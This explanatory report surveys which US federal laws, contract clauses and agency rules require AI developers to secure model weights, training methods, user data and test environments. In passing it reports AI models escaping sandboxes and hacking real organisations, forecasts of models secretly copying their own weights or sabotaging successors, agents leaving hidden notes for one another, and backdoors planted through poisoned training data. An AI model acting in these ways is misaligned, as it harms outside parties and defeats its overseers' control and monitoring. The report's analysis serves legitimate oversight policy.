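# Federal cybersecurity requirements for AI developers in the United States: what binds, what the executive orders leave open, and proposals to close the gap

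## What does an AI developer have to secure, and when is a rule binding?

Federal cybersecurity requirements for AI developers are their duties under United States law to protect the advanced AI models they build, the code and data behind those models, and the computers that run them. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level, have the most at stake. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Using AI to attack or defend other people's networks is a separate subject, though the two overlap when a developer's model breaks into someone else's system.

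Federal agencies have published cybersecurity advice for AI developers, but the advice is not law. Even a law can require "reasonable" care without specifying what a company must do.

### What a developer holds

A developer's most concentrated asset is its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for that training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). RAND, a policy research organisation, called weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, since they condense the data, research and computing power that went into training.

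The thief also escapes the developer's controls. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who has the model file can train the model to stop refusing and share the altered version. The effect would resemble the release of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, but would probably be worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that closed models are on average more capable, and that thieves have none of a legitimate company's reputational, legal or commercial reasons for caution.

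A rule that covers only the theft of model weights would not address tampering. An attacker who can change the weights, or the data used to train the model, could plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off) or a secret loyalty to someone other than the developer and its users. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes one indirect route. Developers use automated filters to keep bad material out of training data. An attacker corrupts the data used to train those filters, which makes them less accurate, and poisoned text then reaches the model.

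Training methods and code are harder to guard than weights because they have no single location. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. These sit in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to leak in casual conversation. Their value is large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

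A thief who steals a model's weights has one working system immediately, while a thief who steals a method can use it to improve every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Someone who had stolen this technique before publication could have made any language model they trained much more usable.

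User data is the most familiar asset on the list. People and companies paste medical histories, contracts and source code into AI systems, and some give these systems access to their email or internal networks. Theft of this data would expose users to fraud, blackmail or espionage, and an intruder could use stolen access credentials to enter customers' systems.

The computing clusters that train and run models matter for security partly because a running model's weights sit in the memory of the cluster's chips. An intruder there may be able to get the weights without breaking into the place where the company stores them. An intruder could also spoil a training run, cut off customers, or steal computing time, which is scarce and expensive.

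Unreleased research findings have only recently become an obvious security problem. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, the newer federal encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. On December 2, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had said that companies' discoveries affected some cryptography now in use, but they also saw no "immediate and widespread" threat.

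Such a finding is dangerous because of the delay between discovery and repair. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. They also reported that a June 2026 executive order gives agencies until 2035 to finish replacing their old cryptography, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Someone who stole the method today might therefore have years to use it. Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld their methods, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Protecting the findings means protecting the models too, since someone with the right model could perhaps find the same weaknesses again. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, but their statement cites no legal duty to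 keep the findings safe.

The remaining item is containment, the measures that keep a model inside a test environment, or keep a model in internal use away from systems it should not reach. Developers test how well their models can hack by letting them try in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from real networks. If containment fails, the model may harm people or organisations outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic, Google and Meta also said that their models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations or websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Many researchers at these companies think there could have been hundreds,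 or even thousands, of such escapes.

### Outsiders, insiders and the developer's own agents

Outside attackers range from lone criminals to the intelligence services of large states, and a defence that stops a lone criminal may do little against an intelligence service. RAND's scale of security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, is based on this difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that private companies are at a disadvantage in judging the threats they face because they lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have.

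Insiders are employees and contractors who already have access. Some steal for money, under threat or out of conviction, and others talk too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human spying and weaknesses in personnel and procedure as highly feasible ways for attackers at every level of ability to get at training methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) observes that a disloyal employee can use a company's powerful internal models to do far more damage than before.

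The developer's own AI agents are the newest source of harm. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, often with a legitimate login that an outside attacker would first have to obtain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists, among other risks, that a model might covertly copy out its own weights or sabotage the training of its successors. Those risks are still forecasts, but the escapes of summer 2026 happened. Supervision is also limited. Chris Painter, president of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they test, because there is so much data.

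These differences matter when drafting a rule because background checks on staff don't protect against an AI agent, and an engineer can disclose secrets from memory despite a firewall. An attack can also span categories, since a foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee or hijack an AI agent.

### Where a binding duty comes from

A requirement is binding if breaking it has legal consequences. It can come from a statute, which Congress passes and can apply to everyone in a class it defines, or from a regulation, which an agency writes under authority granted by a statute. An agency or court can also issue an order that binds only a named party, for example to settle an investigation. A company can also take on duties by contract. A developer that wants to sell to a federal department may have to accept the department's security terms, which don't bind a rival with no federal customers.

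Companies may join or ignore a voluntary framework without breaking the law, however detailed it is. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and a Commerce Department centre issued guidance on test environments that Johnson describes as the government's most detailed on that subject. The guidance is not legally binding, but in it the agencies advise developers to bring in external auditors, write policies for shutting down a model or test, and search their systems for hidden channels that agents might use to leave each other notes. They also warn against relying only on AI systems to restrain a model under test.

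An executive order is a written instruction from the President, normally to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction by an attorney at Congress's research service, explains that no statute gives Presidents a general power to issue them and that an order has legal effect only if it draws on the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress. The President's constitutional powers mostly concern the armed forces and foreign affairs, so an order on domestic matters usually needs a statute to authorize it.

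The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the test that courts still use. Presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President acts against Congress's will.

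In April 2020, by contrast, President Trump relied on the Defense Production Act when he issued an executive order to keep meat and poultry plants running through the pandemic. The Act lets a President give defence-related contracts priority and allocate materials, services and facilities. An order telling AI companies to encrypt their weights would also raise the question of which statute allowed it. Without such a statute, the President can still tell agencies to use their existing powers, to buy only from secure suppliers or to offer companies a voluntary scheme, as Executive Order 14409 (2026) does. A later President can generally revoke these instructions.

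### Four kinds of rule

Even a binding rule may let a company choose its own level of security. The clauses below are invented examples, all about protecting model weights.

| Kind of rule | Invented clause |
|---|---|
| Named practice | "A developer shall encrypt all stored copies of its weights, and two authorised employees shall approve every transfer." |
| Required result | "A developer's defences shall withstand a six-month attempt by a professional criminal group to copy its weights." |
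| Reasonable security | "A developer shall take precautions that are reasonable in view of the risk." |
| Disclosure | "A developer shall publish an accurate account of how it protects its weights." |

Suppose a developer keeps its weights unencrypted on a server that 2,000 employees can open, and one of them sells a copy. Under the named practice, the developer was in breach from the first day, and an inspector could have found the breach by checking the server. Under the required result, the developer was also in breach, but only a convincing test or the theft itself could show it. Under reasonable security, a court or regulator weighs the precautions against the risk, most likely after the theft, and the developer may argue that its competitors did no better. Under the disclosure clause, the developer complied in full if it had published a truthful description of the server's security.

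The stricter clauses also have drawbacks. A list of required practices goes out of date as attacks change, and it suits some assets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues declined to match specific controls to kinds of know-how, because one training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its inventors' memories, each open to a different kind of theft. A clause that requires a result lets the company choose its means, but someone has to measure the result, and it is hard to prove in advance that a company would withstand an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

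The same technical standard can have different legal force depending on how it is applied. Researchers at RAND have outlined several models, including a government-enforced standard for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, and certification by an industry consortium. A government-enforced standard would bind every high-risk developer, while a federal-use programme would affect only companies that want government business. Industry certification would not by itself create a legal duty.

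The gap in federal law is that no binding rule requires AI developers, because they are AI developers, to follow named security practices or meet a stated level of protection. A company that trains models can owe security duties in its other roles, as an employer, a holder of personal data, and perhaps an exporter or federal contractor. A duty to protect customers' personal data, for instance, applies to an AI company much as it does to a supermarket chain, and may not cover a file of model weights. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI complains more broadly that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices, of whatever kind, to be adequate to the risks of its work.

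## Which general federal laws require security at AI developers?

AI developers have federal security duties mainly because they hold people's personal data or have sold shares to the public. Model weights are not personal data, so most of these laws don't cover them. The main exception is a disclosure rule that would probably require a public company to announce the theft of its weights.

### The FTC Act and consent orders

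Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to nearly every for-profit company. It bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. The section doesn't mention computers, but the FTC has used it against companies with poor data security for more than twenty years. A company deceives its customers if it promises good security and doesn't provide it. Weak security is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if no benefit to consumers or competition outweighs that injury.

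The hotel group Wyndham contested this use of the law after hackers broke into its systems three times and took payment card details from more than 600,000 guests. In 2015 a federal appeals court sided with the FTC. The resulting duty is to maintain reasonable security, and the FTC usually enforces it only after a breach.

Specific requirements come later, in a consent order, a settlement that binds the company the FTC has accused. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of section 5, but once an order is in place, the agency can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

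The failures behind the 2023 order against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, could happen at any software company. Drizly gave an executive access to its code repositories for a one-day event in 2018 and never revoked that access. Two years later, an intruder logged in with a password the executive had also used elsewhere. The intruder found login details for Drizly's cloud databases in the code and used them to copy the records of about 2.5 million customers.

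The order required Drizly to delete personal data it didn't need and to run a written security programme under a named senior employee. Staff who could open customer records had to log in with a second factor that resists phishing, which ruled out text message codes. Drizly also had to test its defences regularly and pay an independent assessor to examine the programme every two years for twenty years. The order bound the chief executive personally, including at some future companies.

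The FTC writes such detailed orders partly because a court required it to. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to make its security reasonable without saying what to do or stop doing. The court considered that command too vague to enforce. An agency can therefore bring a case under a vague standard, but the resulting order must contain specific terms.

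Some AI developers belong to corporate groups under FTC orders. The FTC imposed twenty-year orders on Google in 2011, Facebook (now Meta) in 2020 and Twitter (now X, in the same group as the developer xAI) in 2022. All three orders arose from how the companies handled users' personal information on social networks, not from their AI models.

Drizly's controls would help protect weights stored on the same systems as customer records. But the order applied to information about individual consumers, so a developer under similar terms could comply fully while leaving its weights on a separate, badly protected server.

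The FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case under section 5 if a developer falsely told customers that it guarded its model weights to a certain level and the claim affected their choices. Unfairness would be harder to prove. Wyndham's guests suffered because thieves had their card numbers, whereas a stolen model might injure people much later, through frauds or cyberattacks that the thief could perhaps have carried out with another model. An unfairness case over weights would also be new, because the FTC's security cases have been about personal information.

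### Disclosure by public companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates publicly traded companies. Its cybersecurity rules now cover more of the AI industry than they did a year ago. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), listed in June. Google's parent company and Meta have been public for years.

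The SEC's (2023) rules require a company to publicly report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in an investment decision. The deadline runs from the company's decision about materiality, not from the break-in, so the rules also forbid unreasonable delay in making that decision. The Attorney General can postpone a report that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, as a report on the theft of a very capable model might well do.

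The SEC's cybersecurity incident rule is the general federal rule that most clearly covers stolen weights. It defines an incident as an unauthorised event on a company's information systems that endangers those systems or "any information" in them, which includes a model file. For a company whose value rests on a few models, the theft of the best one would almost certainly be material. If an employee described a training method to a competitor in conversation, that would probably fall outside the definition, because nothing happened on the company's information systems.

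The report may be brief, but it must cover the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. Some commenters asked the SEC to also require an account of lost intellectual property, but the final rule doesn't list it. Others opposed early reports altogether, arguing that an announcement could warn an intruder still inside the network or attract other attackers to the same weakness. The SEC partly addressed these concerns by narrowing the required details and adding the Attorney General's delay.

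A separate provision, Item 106, applies even when no incident has occurred. It requires public companies to describe in their annual reports how they identify and manage material cybersecurity risks, and how directors and managers oversee that work. The requirement covers a company's processes "if any", so a company with none can comply by saying so. Investors might punish that company, but the SEC could not use Item 106 to order it to adopt security measures such as encryption.

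Item 106 applies to annual reports, not to the document a company files before its first share sale, though that document must still warn investors of significant risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's. Such warnings expose a company to lawsuits if they are misleading, but they do not commit it to any particular security measure.

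The SEC once argued that an older law required public companies to protect their digital assets. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had corrupted to get into its customers' networks. The law requires public companies to keep internal accounting controls that limit access to their assets, and the SEC argued that SolarWinds' source code and databases were such assets. A federal judge rejected this in July 2024, holding that the provision is about financial accounting. The judge let the SEC pursue a claim that SolarWinds had misled investors about its security, but the agency dropped the whole case in November 2025. Had the SEC's reading prevailed, the agency could easily have applied it to model weights.

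The SEC may cut back even its disclosure rules. On January 13, 2026, it began a review of Regulation S-K, which contains Item 106 (DLA Piper, *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K*). In April, five financial trade associations urged it to rescind both Item 106 and the incident rule, or at least to narrow them substantially (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). The same associations had petitioned against the incident rule in May 2025 (cited in SIFMA, 2026, *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*).

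### The bulk data rule

The Justice Department's bulk data rule comes closest to a general law that requires specific technical controls. It took effect in April 2025 and is meant to stop foreign governments from acquiring large collections of Americans' sensitive data through ordinary business deals. It applies to companies and individuals in the United States that would give such data to six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) or to people and companies with specified ties to them.

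The rule covers health, financial, biometric, genetic and location data, along with certain combinations of personal identifiers. Data in each category counts as "bulk" once it concerns more than a set number of Americans, such as 10,000 for health data and 100 for human genomic data. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or names are removed.

Some deals, such as selling bulk data to a Chinese company, are illegal. Others, including employment, investment and vendor agreements, are "restricted", which means that an American company may go ahead only if it meets security requirements written by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. For example, an AI developer would have to meet these requirements before hiring a firm in China to sort and label chat transcripts that contain medical details about 50,000 Americans.

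CISA's list is concrete:

- The company keeps an up-to-date inventory of the systems involved and names someone responsible for their security.
- It repairs weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit in internet-facing systems within 45 days.
- Users log in with a second factor. Where that isn't feasible, passwords have at least 15 characters.
- The company withdraws access promptly when people leave or change jobs, and it keeps access logs for a year.
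- It combines measures such as encryption, masking and access controls so that the foreign party cannot obtain the protected data in usable form.

The last requirement specifies a result the company must achieve, while the others mostly specify practices. If the company encrypts the data, it must store the keys separately from the data and outside any country of concern. Violations can bring civil penalties of roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violators can go to prison.

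These controls would be a reasonable start on protecting weights, but a developer must implement them only if it enters a restricted transaction with a foreign party, however much personal data it holds. The rule would not apply to the theft of a database as such, because the hacker has no agreement with the company.

The rule mentions models once, in the Justice Department's example of a chatbot trained on bulk health data that can reproduce those records when prompted. Licensing the chatbot to a covered foreign party can amount to an illegal transfer of the data. By the same reasoning, a developer that sold such a party the model's weights might break the rule. But the department is concerned with the patients' records, so the rule would not cover weights that reveal no bulk personal data, even if they could help someone design a weapon.

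### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in important sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA once CISA finalizes the regulation that sets the details. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1 and was still pending on November 10, 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and private companies may do so voluntarily.

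Once the rule takes effect, a company will have 72 hours to report a covered incident after it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. If a company doesn't report, CISA will be able to demand information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Attorney General. Reports under CIRCIA will be confidential, unlike disclosures under the SEC's rule. A developer that lost its weights might have to tell CISA privately within three days and investors publicly later.

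The proposed CIRCIA rule has no category for AI developers, but it would very probably require OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to report cyber incidents. It would cover any company that operates in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors and exceeds the federal size limit for a small business. One of those sectors is information technology, which includes software and online services. The rule would also cover companies of any size that supply information technology to the federal government.

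The final rule may be narrower. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 organisations affected by the proposal, and many public comments asked CISA to reduce its scope. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) interprets CISA's further meetings in June 2026 as a sign of changes to come. When the law firm Wiley published *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* in October, the draft final rule was not public, and it was unclear how much CISA had changed the proposal. A large company could avoid the rule only if CISA dropped the size test or defined the technology sector more narrowly, both of which are possible.

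The proposal counts a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in a company's systems as a reportable incident, which a theft of weights would probably be. If a developer's own model broke into another organisation, the duty to report would fall more naturally on that organisation. In neither case would CIRCIA require better security beforehand. (Several bills in Congress would create incident reporting specifically for AI.)

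### Health, finance and children's data

Some sector laws apply to a model developer because of its customers. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle patient records for them. A developer becomes such a contractor when a hospital sends patient records through its model under the agreement that HIPAA requires. The developer must then control and log access to those records, and the Department of Health and Human Services can penalise it directly. HIPAA generally does not apply when a person types a diagnosis into a consumer chatbot.

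The FTC's Safeguards Rule is unusually specific in requiring lenders, tax preparers and other non-bank financial companies to encrypt customer information, use multi-factor login and either monitor their systems continuously or test them on a fixed schedule. Their contracts with suppliers must also require adequate safeguards, so a developer that processes loan applications for a lender may take on similar duties.

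The children's privacy rule, which the FTC also enforces, covers developers that knowingly serve children under 13. Since April 2026 it has required a written security programme for children's data. Google is probably covered, because it has opened its Gemini assistant to younger children through parent-managed accounts.

All three sets of rules cover the records but not the model that processes them, except perhaps when the model has memorised the records and can repeat them.

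### Computer crime and trade secret law

Stealing model weights is a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, and the Economic Espionage Act punishes the theft of trade secrets, with heavier sentences when the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Neither law requires the owner to protect what was stolen. Prosecutors have to prove what the intruder did and intended, and the victim's carelessness is not an offence. Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Congress limited its use against careless companies by barring suits for the negligent design of hardware or software.

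The two laws treat insiders differently. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a database had not broken the computer crime law, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer with legitimate access to weights might have the same defence after copying them for a competitor. Trade secret law can cover such copying even when the insider had legitimate access. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft. He had taken thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while involved with Chinese technology companies, and Google faced no penalty for failing to stop him.

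Trade secret law gives developers a reason to protect their model weights but doesn't require them to. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a developer that gave thousands of employees access to its weights could find it harder to sue a thief. This incentive is weak when the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, which is unlikely to appear in an American court.

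Computer crime law is even less suited to containment failures. When a developer's model breaks into someone else's network, the developer is no longer the victim, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to those who act knowingly or intentionally. A company that carelessly let a test model escape may not have intended the break-in.

| Law and enforcer | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status in late 2026 | Would it reach stolen weights? |
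|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (FTC) | Nearly all for-profit companies | Reasonable security for consumer data, and honest claims about security | In force | If the developer lied to customers about protecting them; otherwise untested |
| Cyber disclosure rules (SEC) | Companies with publicly traded shares | Reports of material incidents, and a yearly account of security processes, if any | In force, with Item 106 under review | Yes, but only to require disclosure |
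| Bulk data rule (Justice Department) | American parties to certain deals with six countries | CISA's named controls for restricted transactions | In force | No; a sale might count if the model can reproduce bulk personal data |
| CIRCIA (CISA) | As proposed, larger companies in 16 sectors | Incident reports within 72 hours | Not final | Probably, but only to require a confidential report |
| Health, finance and children's rules (Health Department, FTC) | Developers that handle the relevant records | Safeguards for those records | In force | No |
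| Computer crime and trade secret law (Justice Department) | Intruders and thieves | Nothing from the victim | In force | Yes, to punish the thief |

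## What security do federal contracts require?

Federal agencies use contract clauses to require their suppliers to meet security standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes many of these standards, including catalogues of security controls. If a supplier doesn't comply, the agency can end the contract, and the government can bar the company from future ones. A company that falsely claims to comply while billing the government also risks a suit under the False Claims Act, which allows damages of three times the government's loss.

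Most of these clauses protect the government's information, wherever the supplier keeps it. The simplest sets 15 basic safeguards for company systems that hold non-public information from a federal contract. The supplier must, for example, limit access to authorised users, escort visitors and fix software flaws promptly. An overhaul of the purchasing rules gave the clause a new number, but the same 15 safeguards are still expected to apply, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*. An AI developer that wants to serve agencies over the internet must meet a much longer list of requirements.

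### FedRAMP and cloud services

Agencies mostly use AI models as cloud services, which run on the supplier's computers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of such services once, so that agencies can reuse the results. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs FedRAMP. No law requires a developer to apply, but federal policy directs agencies to use FedRAMP for cloud services that hold their data, so a developer without FedRAMP approval has trouble selling to them.

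FedRAMP grades services by the harm a breach could do. At the Moderate level, meant for data whose loss would cause serious but not catastrophic harm, the traditional route involves 323 controls from a NIST catalogue. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence that the defences work. One of its indicators is a phishing-resistant login method, much like the one the FTC required of Drizly.

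OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the OpenAI API, which lets other software use its models, had obtained Moderate authorisation through the 20x route. The authorisation covers particular products, not the whole company. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate government versions that lack some features of the commercial ones, and agencies must send API requests to designated addresses.

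FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) defines what the review must include. A provider has to list every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and everything on that list falls inside the authorisation. The rule is meant to keep the boundary narrow, so that providers don't face a review of components that don't affect the security of the service.

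### What falls inside the boundary

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture from an authorised cloud environment. The developer trained the model on a separate cluster, keeps the master copy of the weights in its research network, and doesn't train on the department's conversations. FedRAMP's scope rule doesn't mention weights or training clusters, so the answers below apply the rule's general test to both.

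| Part of the developer's systems | Inside the authorisation? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that run the department's chatbot and store its chats | Yes | They handle federal data |
| Copy of the weights on those servers | Yes | It processes federal data, and a change to it could corrupt the answers |
| Software that installs new model versions on those servers | Very probably | An intruder could use it to install a corrupted model |
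| Master copy of the weights | Doubtful | Its theft exposes no federal data, but tampering could spread to the department's copy |
| Training cluster | Probably not | It holds no federal data, though sabotage there could also end up in the chatbot |
| Servers that run the same model for commercial customers | No, if fully separate | They neither handle nor affect federal data |

The doubtful cases depend on the word "likely". An assessor could insist on including the cluster because a backdoor planted during training would affect every answer the department receives. The developer could reply that it inspects and tests each model before release and uses a digital fingerprint to confirm that nobody altered the file on its way to the government servers. The developer would probably win, because the rule favors narrow boundaries.

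A spy who copies the master file of the model's weights learns nothing about the Department of Agriculture, so the test gives no reason to include that file on grounds of secrecy. FedRAMP's controls protect the department's copy, but the same weights are also on the research network and the commercial servers, and a thief needs only one copy. A foreign government could therefore steal the model even if FedRAMP worked as designed.

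But if the developer trained a special version on the department's records, the cluster would handle federal data and so would fall inside the boundary for that work.

### GSA's clause for AI purchases

GSA has since added an AI-specific contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to purchasing policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The effective date was October 19, 2026, but contracting officers could use the clause immediately and could also add it to existing contracts.

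GSA's AI contract clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and processes government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI. Wiley noted that GSA planned to add the clause in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that agencies across the government can order from. The clause could therefore reach many AI sellers quickly.

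The security terms in GSA's clause concern the data. According to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026), the June 2026 draft would have required suppliers to report incidents within 72 hours, keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, and certify in writing that they had deleted it when the contract ended. GSA revised the text after receiving more than 75 comments. Under the final clause, a contractor must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause, and within seven days of a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. Companies that host or maintain the service may access government data only as far as the contract requires.

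GSA also narrowed the duties of subcontractors. The June draft based them on a company's role, such as developing or operating the model, while the final clause bases them on whether the company handles government data. Nvidia, the chip maker, had argued for this in its comments: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This approach is sensible if the purpose is to keep agencies' prompts private, but a company that builds a model and supplies it through a reseller may never handle government data, in which case the clause gives it no security duties. Even if a developer sells directly to the government, the theft of a master copy of its model from its research network would probably not violate the clause.

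### The end of mandatory software attestations

For a short time, agencies also had to ask how suppliers secured the systems they used to develop software. Securing their own networks would not have protected SolarWinds' customers, because they installed the corrupted updates themselves. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, directing NIST to describe secure software development and the White House budget office to make agencies follow that guidance when buying software.

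The budget office did so in September 2022. It instructed agencies to use software only from producers that attested in writing to following NIST's practices, and CISA published a standard form in March 2024. On that form a senior company official stated, among other things, that the company:

- kept its development and build environments separate from each other and protected each one;
- used multi-factor login in those environments;
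- encrypted sensitive data such as passwords;
- monitored the environments for intrusions;
- tracked where the components of its software came from.

These practices covered more of a developer's business than FedRAMP's boundary does, because they applied to how the product was made. A training cluster is arguably a development environment, and a chatbot sold as a cloud service counted as software. However, the form did not mention model weights, and the government mostly accepted the company's answers without checking them. In January 2025, President Biden tried to strengthen the system with an order that called for machine-readable attestations, which CISA would check. President Trump removed that part of the order in June 2025.

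In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs, so a particular contract may still require a developer to submit the attestation form.

### Defence contracts and SP 800-171

Defence purchases have stricter terms. The main clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, comes from the Pentagon's supplement to the general purchasing rules. It requires contractors to protect "covered defense information", which is unclassified but sensitive material that the Pentagon supplies or that a contractor produces for it. Systems that hold such information must meet NIST Special Publication 800-171. Revision 2 of that document, the version the Pentagon uses, contains 110 requirements. They include these:

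- Users need a second login factor to reach the system over a network, and administrators need one even at the machine itself.
- The company divides sensitive duties among several people, so that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.
- The network blocks all traffic by default and lets through only what the company has specifically allowed.
- Encryption that protects the information uses modules validated under the federal standard.
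- Staff wipe or destroy storage media before disposal or reuse.

An inspector could check most of these requirements by looking at settings and records. The requirements would also help protect model weights. A network that blocks outgoing traffic by default makes it harder to send out a very large file, and divided duties would stop an engineer from approving a transfer alone.

The clause applies to weights only if they count as covered defense information. DFARS's *Subpart 204.73* lists data sets, source code and executable code among its examples of technical information, so a model file could qualify. But the information must also be connected to the contract, and must either have a military or space application or need protection under another federal rule. A model trained for the Navy on restricted sonar recordings would probably meet these conditions. A general-purpose model that a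 developer built with its own money and sells to everyone probably would not, even if the Navy buys it.

The clause also reaches some developers that have no contract with the Pentagon. A rule in the Federal Register (2016) requires defence contractors to choose outside cloud providers that match the FedRAMP Moderate baseline if those providers will store or process covered defense information. An aircraft manufacturer that wants its engineers to paste restricted drawings into a chatbot must therefore find one with that level of protection. (When the Pentagon buys a cloud service for itself, a different clause applies its own cloud security guide, which builds on FedRAMP.)

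When a cyber incident affects covered defense information or a system that holds it, the contractor must report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. An intrusion confined to a commercial training cluster would not normally trigger these requirements.

### How CMMC checks compliance

For years the Pentagon largely trusted contractors to assess their own compliance. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence company, reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its compliance with SP 800-171. In 2022 a consultant it had hired put the score at minus 142, on a scale that goes down to minus 203. MORSECORP left the old score in the Pentagon's database for almost another year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

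The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is meant to catch such failures before the Pentagon awards a contract. It has three levels. Level 1 covers the 15 basic safeguards, and the company assesses itself every year. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and either the company or an outside assessor checks them, depending on the contract. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, including a security operations centre staffed around the clock, to defend against well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Government assessors check Level 3.

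The Pentagon began putting CMMC into contracts in November 2025, starting mostly with self-assessments. Outside certification at Level 2 was due to spread a year later, but the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended that second phase on July 13, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Purchasing offices can still ask for self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and the duty to meet SP 800-171 remains. The suspension saves suppliers the cost of an outside assessment, but it also restores the reliance on self-assessment that CMMC was supposed to end.

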